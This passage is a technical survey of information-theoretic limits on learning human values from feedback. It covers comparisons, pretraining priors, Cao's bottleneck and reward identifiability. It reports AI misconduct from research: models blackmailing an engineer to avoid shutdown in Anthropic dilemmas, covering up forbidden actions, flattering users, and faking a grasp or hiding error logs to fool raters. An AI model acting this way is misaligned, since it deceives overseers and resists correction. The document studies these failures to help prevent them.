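Allowing 10 percent of the values to be wrong cuts the minimum number of comparisons almost in half, and each further error allowed saves less. At 16 percent, the minimum is one comparison per value. A learner can reach this minimum without an error-correcting code by asking about each value once and believing every answer.

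Tolerating errors saves far fewer bits if any error ruins the whole result, as with a phone number. A learner that accepts a 10 percent chance of complete failure on a million-bit target still needs about 900,000 bits. Whether human values are fragile in this way is a question about the distortion measure, and the number of bits a learner needs can't be calculated until someone answers it.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, use rate-distortion theory to let a learner choose its own target. They study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees what reward it brings, as with the coins of unknown bias described earlier. Most methods aim for the best option, which takes R(0) bits about the environment to identify. An option that falls short by an acceptable amount takes R(D) bits, which is never more and often much less. In each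 round, their algorithm picks the target action Ã that minimizes

I(E; Ã) + β × (average squared shortfall of Ã)

where E is the environment, and the shortfall is the difference in average reward between the best option and Ã. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the target. The designer sets β, the number of bits worth spending to avoid one unit of squared shortfall. The learner repeats the calculation as its knowledge grows.

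Arumugam and Van Roy prove that over T rounds the total reward lost, compared with always choosing the best option, is at most

2√(Γ T I(E; Ã)) + 2Tε

This bound holds for every target action Ã. Γ is an upper limit on the squared loss per bit gained, and ε is the typical shortfall of Ã. The first term is the loss from learning the target, and it halves if the target has a quarter of the bits. The second term is the loss from settling for that target. It grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the first term grows only with the square root of that number, so a rough target makes most sense for a learner with little time.

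In simulations with up to 250 options, a β near zero made choices almost random. A very large β matched Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best. With some values in between, the learner found the best option in fewer rounds than with Thompson sampling. A learner that tolerates small shortfalls can still end up with the best option if the second-best falls short by more than the tolerance.

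Some parts of a target matter more than others. In *Deciding What to Model* (2022), Arumugam and Van Roy describe a learner that faces many problems at once, where the n-th problem can contribute at most 1/n to the reward. If there are a million problems, the first thousand account for 52 percent of the maximum reward. If every problem takes the same number of bits to learn, the learner can get about half of the maximum reward with a thousandth of the bits needed to learn them all. A standard method keeps trying to learn every problem, including those that add very little to the reward.

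The guarantee for the new method covers either the simplest model that meets a given standard or the best model that fits a given capacity. The second version suits a developer with a fixed budget. For example, 100,000 comparisons supply 36,600 bits. If there were a million equally important yes/no values to learn, a learner with that many bits would get at least 39 percent of them wrong. If a few thousand values matter far more than the rest, the learner could get nearly all of those right with the same number of bits.

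### What pretraining has already paid for

A language model has trained on an enormous amount of text in which people praise, forbid, regret and argue about things, so it begins with an uneven prior over possible values. In the capacity bound, S is what the model learned from that text, and the number of bits needed to specify a target v falls from −log₂ P(v) to −log₂ P(v | S).

Suppose a concept of good behavior takes a million bits to describe from scratch, but a model already represents it as one of a million concepts to which it assigns equal probability of being the target. Identifying it through feedback then takes only 20 bits, or 55 comparisons instead of 2.7 million. Pretraining supplied the other 999,980 bits. At Ord's estimate of about 3 bits per token, every 330,000 tokens of text contain a million bits, although most of those bits concern other things.

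Identifying a concept takes more bits when the model assigns it a low probability, but the number rises slowly. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a concept a thousand times less likely than average takes 30 bits in total, or about 82 comparisons. This assumes that the comparisons can distinguish the intended concept from the alternatives.

### The shortest program for a task

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bits it takes to get a particular skill out of a model. The superficial alignment hypothesis says that language models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mostly brings these out. Supporters had cited how few examples, changed parameters or words of instruction are enough to adapt a model, while critics had noted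 that a model often keeps improving with more training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the hypothesis precise by defining the complexity of a task at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest such program that can also use a given model's parameters, and the difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity to tasks with unlimited inputs and, like rate-distortion theory, allows for imperfect performance. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple given a pretrained model.

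Each short program contains a prompt, training examples for the model to learn from before it is used, or the parameters of a small adapter. The model helps compress the prompts and examples, since text it predicts well takes few bits to store. A program's length includes its code and stored data, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

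Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 percent. A program about 275 times as large, at 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), raised it another 6.2 points, to 78.4 percent. For Olmo3 7B, a program of 3,992 bits raised the standard score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

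About 12,000 comparisons provide as much information as a 4,358-bit program contains. But a program's length measures how much a learner has to find out, not how hard it is to find. The researchers found their programs using training data and tests that show how well each program works, and a person comparing outputs provides much less guidance.

The study also shows why counting changed parameters can overstate what a model has learned. Earlier researchers compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter, which would be 3 billion bits for the smallest model, SmolLM3 3B. The whole GSM8K training dataset takes only about 30 million bits, and an update computed from it can't contain more information about the task than the dataset does.

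Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. With a randomly initialized Olmo3 7B, no program they tried solved more than 1.1 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 67.6 percent after pretraining. But the pretrained model needed long programs to reach its best scores, around 5 million bits for GSM8K and 25 million for an instruction-following test. SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its maximum on GSM8K. Post-training, the developer's later training on instructions, preferences and rewards, improved the models and made them much easier to adapt. After post-training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference.

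The bits that a post-trained model no longer needs to be given are now in its parameters. Some may have come directly from the training data for GSM8K and the instruction test, which both models' post-training data included.

These program lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist and no algorithm can find the shortest one for every task. The 13-parameter update described earlier takes only 208 bits, though for a different model. The researchers could not estimate how complex the tasks are without a model, so they don't know how much information the models contain about them. The results also concern tasks rather than values. A computer can check the answer to a math problem against a known answer, but no such check exists for whether a model has understood what people want. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call their models "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion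 with work on AI safety.

### The argument that values must be low-dimensional

The LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that an AI can learn human values only if they vary along few dimensions. It suggests that evolution compressed human motivation into a few simple signals so that small genetic changes could adjust behavior. The inconsistency of human values would then be a side effect of this compression, and a hopeful sign that an AI could learn them.

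The argument rests on a formula from Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They consider a learner that watches an expert, such as a driver, and assumes that the expert maximizes a weighted sum of k known features. The features might include speed and distance from other cars. The learner doesn't know the weights. It will come within ε of the expert's performance, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

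m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln (2k/δ)

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less, so that the learner looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, for which the formula gives these numbers:

| Steps ahead | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| 100 (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, and that low-dimensional values would reduce that number by a factor of about 200.

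However, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and the post treats this as the number required. Their method estimates the expert's average on every feature so accurately that no set of weights could cause a shortfall of more than ε. Another method, or a learner with a better prior, may need far fewer demonstrations. If the numbers were requirements, they would also make low-dimensional values impractical to learn from demonstrations, since 120 million demonstrations are hardly more realistic than 21 billion. The horizon also matters almost as much as the number of features. Increasing the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of demonstrations by 100, while going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies it by 177.

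The capacity bound gives a much smaller minimum number of comparisons. If each weight has 128 equally likely levels, specifying it takes 7 bits. Ten weights then take 70 bits, or at least 192 comparisons, and a thousand take 7,000 bits, or at least about 19,000 comparisons. Fewer dimensions reduce the number of comparisons needed, but by this measure even a thousand would not make human values infeasible to learn.

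The post proposes a test that doesn't depend on the formula. If values have about ten dimensions, a model that predicts people's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that. The post also cites an experiment on a language model in which four components, which accounted for about 15 percent of the total variance, reproduced nearly all of the effect of alignment training.

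### Pointing at goodness and describing it

One commenter on the post offered similar evidence from research on emergent misalignment. In these experiments, a model trained to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as giving false medical advice. Often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control the change. A direction is a pattern of activity whose strength can be written as a single number. The commenter took this to mean that a model's understanding of morality occupies a very small space.

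Another commenter replied that the direction points to goodness without describing it. A model probably also has one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but a single 16-bit number could not convey the idea of an elephant to an alien who had never heard of one, because the number works only for a receiver that already has the concept. The dimension of such a direction therefore doesn't show how much data a mind needs to learn about goodness.

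In a model whose internal activity consists of 4,096 numbers, writing down a direction at 16 bits per number takes 65,536 bits. Picking one from a list of a million directions takes 20 bits. Neither figure includes the bits in the parameters that determine what the model does when the direction is active, and those parameters contain its idea of goodness.

The first commenter accepted this, but pointed out that the description can't be arbitrarily long. An 8-billion-parameter model with 8 bits per parameter contains a decent approximation of goodness, along with everything else it has learned. The model's size, 64 billion bits, is therefore an upper bound on the length of the description. Conveying that many bits at 0.366 bits per comparison would take 175 billion comparisons, so the bound doesn't settle whether people could ever teach a model goodness from scratch.

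The second commenter also doubted that a genetic bottleneck would keep values simple. The reward signals in the brain stem may be fairly simple, but what a brain learns from them also depends on a lifetime of complicated experience. With unlimited computing power, a few bits might be enough to work out human values, because simple physical laws generated both the reward signals and the experience. This also weakens the claim that human values have a high Kolmogorov complexity, since that measure ignores how long a program takes to run. The commenter thought that, for any real learner, human values are complicated but don't take up all the spare capacity of a human brain.

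If it is enough to point a pretrained model to the concept of human values it already has, teaching it those values could take tens or hundreds of bits. If that concept is vague or wrong in places, people also have to supply the missing parts of the description.

### How far short texts change behavior

Experiments at the AI company Anthropic suggest that a fairly small amount of text can change a model's behavior well beyond the situations the text covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma.

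| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, even though the AI in the advice only talked and never had to act. A model trained on the advice also did better in a broader automated audit than models trained on the test-like dilemmas.

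Three million tokens contain millions of bits, but few of them came from people. Claude Sonnet 4 itself wrote both sides of the conversations, guided by instructions and by Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Like an AI judge's verdicts, the conversations add no information about Anthropic's intentions beyond what was already in the constitution, the instructions, the researchers' choices and the model's training. In the last step of writing, the model revised each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, misbehavior rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent, so most of the training's benefit seems to have come from the constitution's guidance.

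In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't written to resemble the test. In similar experiments, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers think that models without this training treated the test's dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. On this view, the model already had a concept of a well-behaved AI, and the training mostly made it more likely to act like one.

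It did not do so completely. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution had learned the description but did not fully apply it to themselves, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test produced the narrowest improvement. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail close to zero, but in situations unlike its training, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues caution that these results don't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't test, and that they ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models.

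Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, in Anthropic's experience, alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

The two accounts are compatible if the first improvements take few bits and the last ones take many, as they did for Olmo3 32B on math problems. A few pages of principles may be enough to change what a model does in most of the situations its developers test. Getting it to behave well in the remaining situations could take many more bits, and neither the experiments on tasks nor those on Claude show how many.

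## The claim that more labels cannot remove the error

Under the general bound, a learner that needs more bits can get them by asking more questions. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, independent researcher Cao (2025) argues that this eventually stops working. Cao derives a minimum error that does not depend on the size of the dataset, and concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound" while the complexity of people's values and the capacity of their feedback stay fixed. Whether this result applies to a real project depends on whether its labels all concern the same target and on how people arrive at them.

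### From values to judgment to label

Cao divides human feedback into two stages. A person first judges the case at hand based on their values, then expresses that judgment as a label. The learner sees the label and the context, such as a user's request, but not the judgment.

Each stage has its own capacity. The cognitive capacity is the most information the judgment can carry about the target, and the articulation capacity is the most the label can carry about the judgment. By the data processing inequality, the label can't carry more information about the target than either capacity allows, so Cao defines the total capacity as the smaller of the two, averaged over contexts. If a judgment can carry 20 bits about the target, a yes-or-no answer limits the total to 1 bit, while an essay that could hold 200 bits leaves it at 20.

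Cao notes that this minimum is a conservative limit. The true figure can be lower because both stages lose information. In the earlier example of people who repeated their comparisons after three days, the two stages carry 0.37 and 0.28 bits, but a choice carries only 0.12 bits about the target. Cao calculates the capacities for a given distribution of targets, whereas Shannon used the most favorable one.

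Cao expects the cognitive stage to be the usual bottleneck, citing research in which people plan with simplified mental pictures of a task. For comparisons, the bottleneck seems more likely to be in conveying the judgment. The experts in *GDPval* probably formed judgments containing many bits of information, but each choice conveyed only about a third of a bit. The cognitive stage matters more when people explain themselves at length, or when they give so many labels that they have little of their judgment left to convey.

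### Targets that allow no compromise

Like Raginsky and Rakhlin's argument, the lower bound needs a set of M targets so different that no action suits two of them. An action that suits a target has a loss of at most ε there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every other action has a loss of at least ε + Δ. If all M targets are equally likely and the context reveals nothing about which is the true one, Fano's inequality gives

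average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

where C is the total capacity in bits.

Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ targets and the capacity is 20 bits. If the right action has a loss of 0 and every other action has a loss of 1, the average loss is the probability of choosing wrongly, which is at least 1 − 21/100 = 0.79. Reducing this probability to 5 percent would require a capacity of at least 94 bits.

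A channel that conveys the whole target one time in five and nothing otherwise carries 20 bits on average and gives an error of 0.80, close to the minimum. A channel that always conveys the same 20 binary digits of the target also carries 20 bits, but it leaves 2⁸⁰ possibilities open, so the learner is almost always wrong.

As in the earlier examples, the bound weakens if one action can be good enough for many targets. It also weakens if each mistake adds little to the loss. In one of Cao's examples, the target is a ranking and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items have 45 pairs, and two rankings may disagree on only one of them, so Δ is 1/45. With a capacity of 0.37 bits, the formula guarantees only that the learner gets at least about 2 percent of the pairs wrong, although random guessing would get half of them wrong. A smaller set of rankings that differ more can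 give a stronger bound, and Cao takes the best bound from any suitable set. Someone who wants to apply the result to human values would have to find such a set among them, and Cao lists the need to check this condition for each task as a limitation.

### An upper bound from the same capacity

Cao pairs the minimum error with a maximum from learning theory, known as a PAC-Bayes bound. It limits how much worse a trained model does on new cases than on its training data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

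error on new cases ≤ error on training data + √((K + ln (1/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of labels, and K measures how far training has moved the model from a starting distribution fixed before seeing the data. K is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Cao shows that the average K is at most m times the capacity, plus other terms, including the information the context carries about the target.

Substituting this limit on K into the formula cancels m and leaves a capacity term of √(C/2), with C in nats. For a comparison that carries 0.37 bits, the term is 0.36, however many labels there are. It reaches 1 at 2.9 bits per label and 2.6 at 20 bits. Since the error can't exceed 1, the term sets no limit above 2.9 bits. More informative feedback therefore lowers the minimum error but raises this maximum.

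The maximum is much more useful when K is small for some other reason. The 13-parameter update described earlier takes 208 bits, so its K is at most 144 nats if the starting distribution gives every such update the same probability. After training on 7,500 independent problems, its error on new problems should be within about 10 percentage points of its training error.

### Fitting the quirks of the channel

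Cao also uses the two bounds to explain why models learn to flatter users or to exploit mistakes in their reward. A model learns from its labels about the targets and about everything else that shaped the labels, such as the raters' habits and slips. The channel's capacity limits how much the model can learn about the targets. Cao argues that once the model has learned all it can about them, further training can improve the fit only by learning the quirks of the channel.

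A count of bits supports part of the claim. Suppose people make 10,000 comparisons with an error rate of 16 percent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The labels contain 10,000 bits, of which about 3,660 concern which outputs are better and 6,340 concern the mistakes. A model that reproduces every label has learned both. Memorizing random mistakes doesn't help it on new cases. But if raters tend to prefer flattering answers, the model has learned a rule that will also make it flatter users in future.

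But the count doesn't show which part a model learns first. A preference for flattery may be easy to detect, so a model could learn it long before it has learned most of the useful information.

Cao's formal argument also has a gap. It starts from a model whose training error is close to zero but whose true error is high because capacity is low. The two bounds concern the same error only if training error is measured as the expected loss given the label and the context. By that measure, it can't be close to zero on a large dataset, because labels with little information about the target leave every action with a high expected loss. If training error instead means failing to predict the labels, it can reach zero, but then the upper bound concerns a different error from the lower bound.

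Cao ran no experiments. One test would be to generate labels from a known target, add a habit such as favoring longer answers, and track what a model learns during training. The explanation would gain support if the model picked up the habit mainly after it had stopped learning about the target. Cao suggests limiting the damage by stopping training early, adding noise to the updates or compressing the result.

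### What happens when labels accumulate

In the proof of the lower bound, the learner must act on one label and one context. The target behind that label is drawn independently of the context. The other labels have independent targets, so they carry no information about this one. The learner could use them to learn how people express themselves, but the bound already holds for a learner that knows this perfectly. The minimum error doesn't depend on the number of labels because each target in the proof has only one label.

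If the target stays the same and people judge it afresh each time, m labels can carry up to m times the capacity. In the example, the lower bound on the error after m labels is 1 − (20m + 1)/100, which reaches zero at the fifth label. This argument then no longer rules out success, though five labels might still fail because they could all convey the same 20 bits.

If a person forms a single judgment about the target and draws every label from it, the original minimum error applies again. The labels can reveal the judgment completely, but the judgment contains only 20 bits of information about the target, so the learner's error is still at least 0.79 after a thousand labels.

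| Number of labels | New target for each label | Same target, judged afresh each time | Same target, judged once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |

An assistant that gets a short request from a new user comes closest to having a new target for each label. It has to work out what this person wants now, which the wishes of a million other users don't determine. But real wishes do depend on context. If the request and the assistant's knowledge of people narrowed the 2¹⁰⁰ targets to 2³⁰ equally likely ones, the minimum error would fall from 0.79 to 0.30. The assistant can also ask a question, and the answer gives it a second label about the same target.

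Training a model on comparisons is usually more like the case where the target stays the same and people make new judgments about it. In the backflip experiment, all 900 comparisons concerned the same movement, and the researchers looked at new attempts each time. Developers who want a model to be honest likewise collect many labels about a goal they expect to keep, and each new pair of outputs can reveal something the earlier pairs did not.

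A company that writes its values down once and hires a thousand raters to apply the document is closer to the case of a single judgment. If the document captures 20 of the 100 bits, and the raters add no knowledge of their own about what the company wants, their labels can convey only those 20. The same is true of an AI judge that works from the document. The company would gain more by revising the document after seeing what the trained model does, since each revision is another judgment about the target. Many projects lie between these cases, because raters share some misunderstandings and not others.

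Ordinary tests can't show which case a project is in, because they usually score a model against human judgments and so miss whatever was lost between values and judgment. An experiment would need a target that the researchers know. They could give volunteers a long list of rules to stand in for the volunteers' values and ask them to compare outputs by those rules. Some volunteers would read the list once, and others would consult it before every answer. If a model trained on the first group's labels stopped improving well before it matched the rules, even with more labels, while one trained on the second group's labels kept improving, the bottleneck would be memory of a single reading.

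### Agreement on many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also reaches a pessimistic conclusion, but through communication complexity, the study of how many bits several parties must exchange to complete a task together. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives, each of which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs, tell one another what value they expect, and update. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expectations differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ.

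Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs a number of bits of at least the order of

M N² log (1/ε)

This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because every pair has to agree.

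The result sets a minimum amount of communication for agreement, and the agents can always communicate that much. Nayebi also gives procedures by which ideal agents agree after a finite number of messages, even if each message can only be "high", "medium" or "low". Under Cao's assumptions, by contrast, some error remains whatever the learner does.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should agree on a small set of objectives. But the number of bits required grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, M, so the task becomes intractable only if M is enormous, for instance if nearly every state of the world needs its own objective. For a person and an AI with a thousand objectives and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, apart from an unknown constant factor. That is about a quarter of the estimated information in the Community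 Alignment dataset.

The minimum also grows with the number of states, D, for a narrower class of methods in which each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first construct a shared prior. D can be astronomically large. Agents with limited computing power do worse still. If they learn about each other's beliefs only by drawing samples, and those beliefs differ only about a very rare state, they need an enormous number of samples to detect the difference. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in ways its developers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most.

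The proof supports that recommendation better than it supports the word "inevitable". A disaster that happens once in a million samples probably won't appear in a thousand, but a person who already knows about it can describe it in a sentence. The lower bound for rare states applies only to agents that have to find those states by sampling. The bound also doesn't show that a model will exploit the states its overseers missed.

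Nayebi maps the agents' messages onto preference labels, ratings and safety flags, but the agents in the proof know far more about one another than a model knows about its raters, including which states each of them can tell apart. The definition of success is also different, because agents that all expect the same wrong value have reached agreement, while a learner that has to identify a target has failed if it shares its teacher's mistake.

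The lower bound is a worst case, so its relevance depends on whether real objectives resemble the ones in the proof. Researchers could test this by adding objectives one at a time and measuring how much more communication people and models need to reach agreement. If, for example, agreeing on honesty also resolved much of their disagreement about privacy, total communication would grow more slowly than the number of objectives. Nayebi's case for a short list would be stronger if each new objective required as much communication as the last.

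### Agents with different amounts of memory

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) starts with two agents of different ability that observe the same sequence of events. One has more memory and can use finer distinctions between possible histories. It sends messages to the other over a noiseless channel, at R bits per time step, so that the receiver can act as the sender intends.

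The central argument uses simple counting. Suppose the receiver lumps together four kinds of history that the sender tells apart. A one-bit message has only two values, so at least two of the four must share one, and the receiver can't treat them differently. Some of the sender's intent is lost, whatever code the agents use. If all the distinctions come up equally often, the minimum rate is

log₂ (number of kinds the sender distinguishes) − log₂ (number the receiver distinguishes)

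In one small simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguished 781 kinds of history and an agent with one memory state distinguished 289, which gives 1.4 bits per step. Errors fell sharply near that rate. But some kinds of history came up much more often than others, and accounting for this reduced the theoretical benchmark to 0.29 bits when the agents acted at random and 0.08 when they acted sensibly. In RockSample, a standard test problem, sending more than the critical 3 bits per step reduced the error score from above 0.73 to 0.52. Giving the receiver two memory states instead of one reduced it to 0.17, and giving it three reduced it to 0.11.

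Nixon applies the result to human feedback by treating the AI as the agent with more memory. If each comparison provides up to 2 bits, the number of comparisons should be at least half the difference between the base-2 logarithms of the number of kinds of history the AI and the person can distinguish, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. If an AI distinguished 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of history and a person 2²⁰, the first term would be 40. Nixon calls the formula a structural prediction, "not a computable numerical bound", because nobody knows these numbers for real people and language models. The formula also includes every distinction the AI can make, even those that make no difference to what anyone wants.

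A more basic difficulty is that the theorem concerns messages from the agent with more memory to the one with less, while comparisons go from the person to the AI. In that direction the counting argument gives a minimum of zero, since the AI already makes every distinction the person does. The AI lacks knowledge of the person's values, but the model cannot represent this gap because both agents see the same history. The minimum is also a rate per time step, so dividing it by the number of bits in a comparison gives comparisons per step, not a total.

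The theorem is better suited to estimating how much an AI has to tell a human supervisor about what it has observed. Researchers could test this use by giving supervisors summaries of different lengths and checking whether their mistakes drop sharply at a length predicted in advance. To support the claim that a learner needs a minimum number of comparisons, Nixon's theory would have to cover the case where the person knows something about the target that the AI does not.

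## Feedback that cannot tell the intended goal from its rivals

Channel capacity measures the number of bits regardless of what they are about. A thousand comparisons at 0.366 bits each can carry up to 366 bits about a target and still not show whether the learner should pursue that target or a particular rival. If, for every question asked, a person would give each answer with the same probability under either target, the answers carry zero bits about which of the two is right. The learner's odds between them then do not change, however many answers it collects.

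Rivals that rarely differ are almost as hard to tell apart. Suppose two targets imply opposite answers to one question in a thousand, and the learner picks its questions at random. Only the questions on which the targets differ help it choose between them, and each answer to one of those carries at most 0.366 bits. That averages to at most 0.000366 bits per question, so the learner needs at least about 2,700 questions to gather one bit. If it asks 900, as in the backflip experiment, it has a 41 percent chance of never asking one on which the targets differ.

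A learner that considers both targets can look for questions whose correct answers differ between them, and the majority of five answers to such questions is wrong only about 3 percent of the time. But this works only if someone has thought of the rival and the person answering can see the difference.

### A hand in front of a ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another case from the backflip research. People judged video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object when it wasn't.

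If the object is a ball, two possible goals are "grasp the ball" and "cover the ball with the hand in the camera's image". When one clip shows a grasp and the other a miss, the person picks the grasp under either goal. When one clip shows a grasp and the other a hand in front of the ball, the clips look alike, so the person is equally likely to pick either one, whichever the goal. The answers to every pair have the same probabilities under both goals, so more clips from that camera, however many, would not help tell the goals apart.

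The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Suppose people could then recognize a real grasp and preferred it to a faked one 84 percent of the time. They would still have no preference if covering the ball were the goal. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, a comparison between a real grasp and a faked one would carry about 0.1 bits about which goal is meant. The lines made the answers depend on whether the hand held the ball, but the maximum for a yes/no answer was still one bit.

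### What people want and what raters approve

The white lines dealt with one rival goal, but a more general rival remains, which is to do what raters approve instead of what people want. The two goals call for the same behavior wherever raters judge correctly, but when raters consistently make the same mistake, their answers are evidence for the rival goal.

Suppose that in 1 percent of pairs, one output has a hidden flaw that makes it worse, but raters prefer the flawed output 84 percent of the time. If the target were what people want, a learner that expects random errors 16 percent of the time would predict that raters choose the flawed output only 16 percent of the time. Each answer about such a pair therefore shifts the odds towards "do what raters approve" by an average of 1.63 bits. A thousand comparisons include about ten of these pairs, which together supply 16 bits, enough to overturn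 initial odds of 65,000 to 1 in favor of the intended target. More comparisons from the same raters would make the learner still more confident in the wrong target.

Asking these raters about the pairs on which the two targets disagree doesn't help, because their answers will always match what they approve. The learner needs answers given under better conditions, for instance after the raters have run the program or read an expert's report on it. These answers can rule out "do what raters approve at first sight", but not "do what raters approve after reading the report", which differs from the intended target wherever the report misses something. Each time the raters get better evidence, a rival still remains, but it differs from the intended target in fewer cases.

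The learner can also get the missing information from another source. For example, a developer can tell a language model to grasp the ball and not just appear to. If the model already has both concepts, that instruction may show it which goal is intended, which no number of clips could do.

### Rewards that unlimited feedback leaves open

Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how far several kinds of feedback identify a reward function. In their setting, each step of an episode earns a reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state. They group all reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity within a group is harmless if all its reward functions lead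 to the same result in the intended use.

For comparisons, the ambiguity can be harmless. Suppose people see complete episodes and choose between them with the usual probabilities, which depend on the difference in total reward. Unlimited comparisons then leave only two things open. One is the reward for steps that can never occur. The other is a change called potential shaping, which replaces the reward R with

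R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ assigns a number to each state, with the same number for every starting state, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, this could mean giving a robot 5 points for entering the kitchen and taking them back when it leaves or the episode ends. The extra points cancel out over the episode, so the best behavior stays the same.

This result depends on people making mistakes. Someone who always picked the better episode would reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose outcome A is worth 10 and outcome C is worth 0. Outcome B is better than an even gamble between A and C if B is worth 9, but worse if B is worth 1. Perfect choices between the outcomes would be the same in both cases. With the usual kind of noise, people prefer A to B only 73 percent of the time if B is worth 9, and almost always if B is worth 1. So noise reduces the information about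 which outcome is better, but it can reveal how much better. Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Careless mistakes, which are as common for large differences as for small ones, would reveal nothing about the size of the difference.

Harmless ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and an expert's behavior shows that it is worth 5 on average. The expert may value success at 10 and failure at 0, or the reverse. If the action succeeds 90 percent of the time in a new environment, it is worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations in one environment place essentially no limit on an action's value in another environment wherever the action's results have different probabilities there. The proof requires rewards that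 depend on the next state, as they do in this example.

Comparisons of complete episodes avoid this problem because they can show success and failure separately, but they give no information about situations that could not arise in training. Combining sources of feedback helps if they have different gaps. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of feedback have similar gaps within one environment, so collecting data in several environments is more promising.

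### Raters who see only part of what happened

The results for comparisons assume that people see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the rater sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses according to the expected value under that belief.

In one example, an AI assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without the command. Suppose the rater then considers the two possibilities equally likely. The learner can infer only their average value from the rater's choices. If that average is 4, an installation without the command may be worth 5 and one with it 3, or the values may be 0 and 8. A learner that settles on the second pair of values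 will hide errors, even if it has unlimited answers and knows exactly what the rater believes.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the feedback determines the value of every episode up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to these values that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees.

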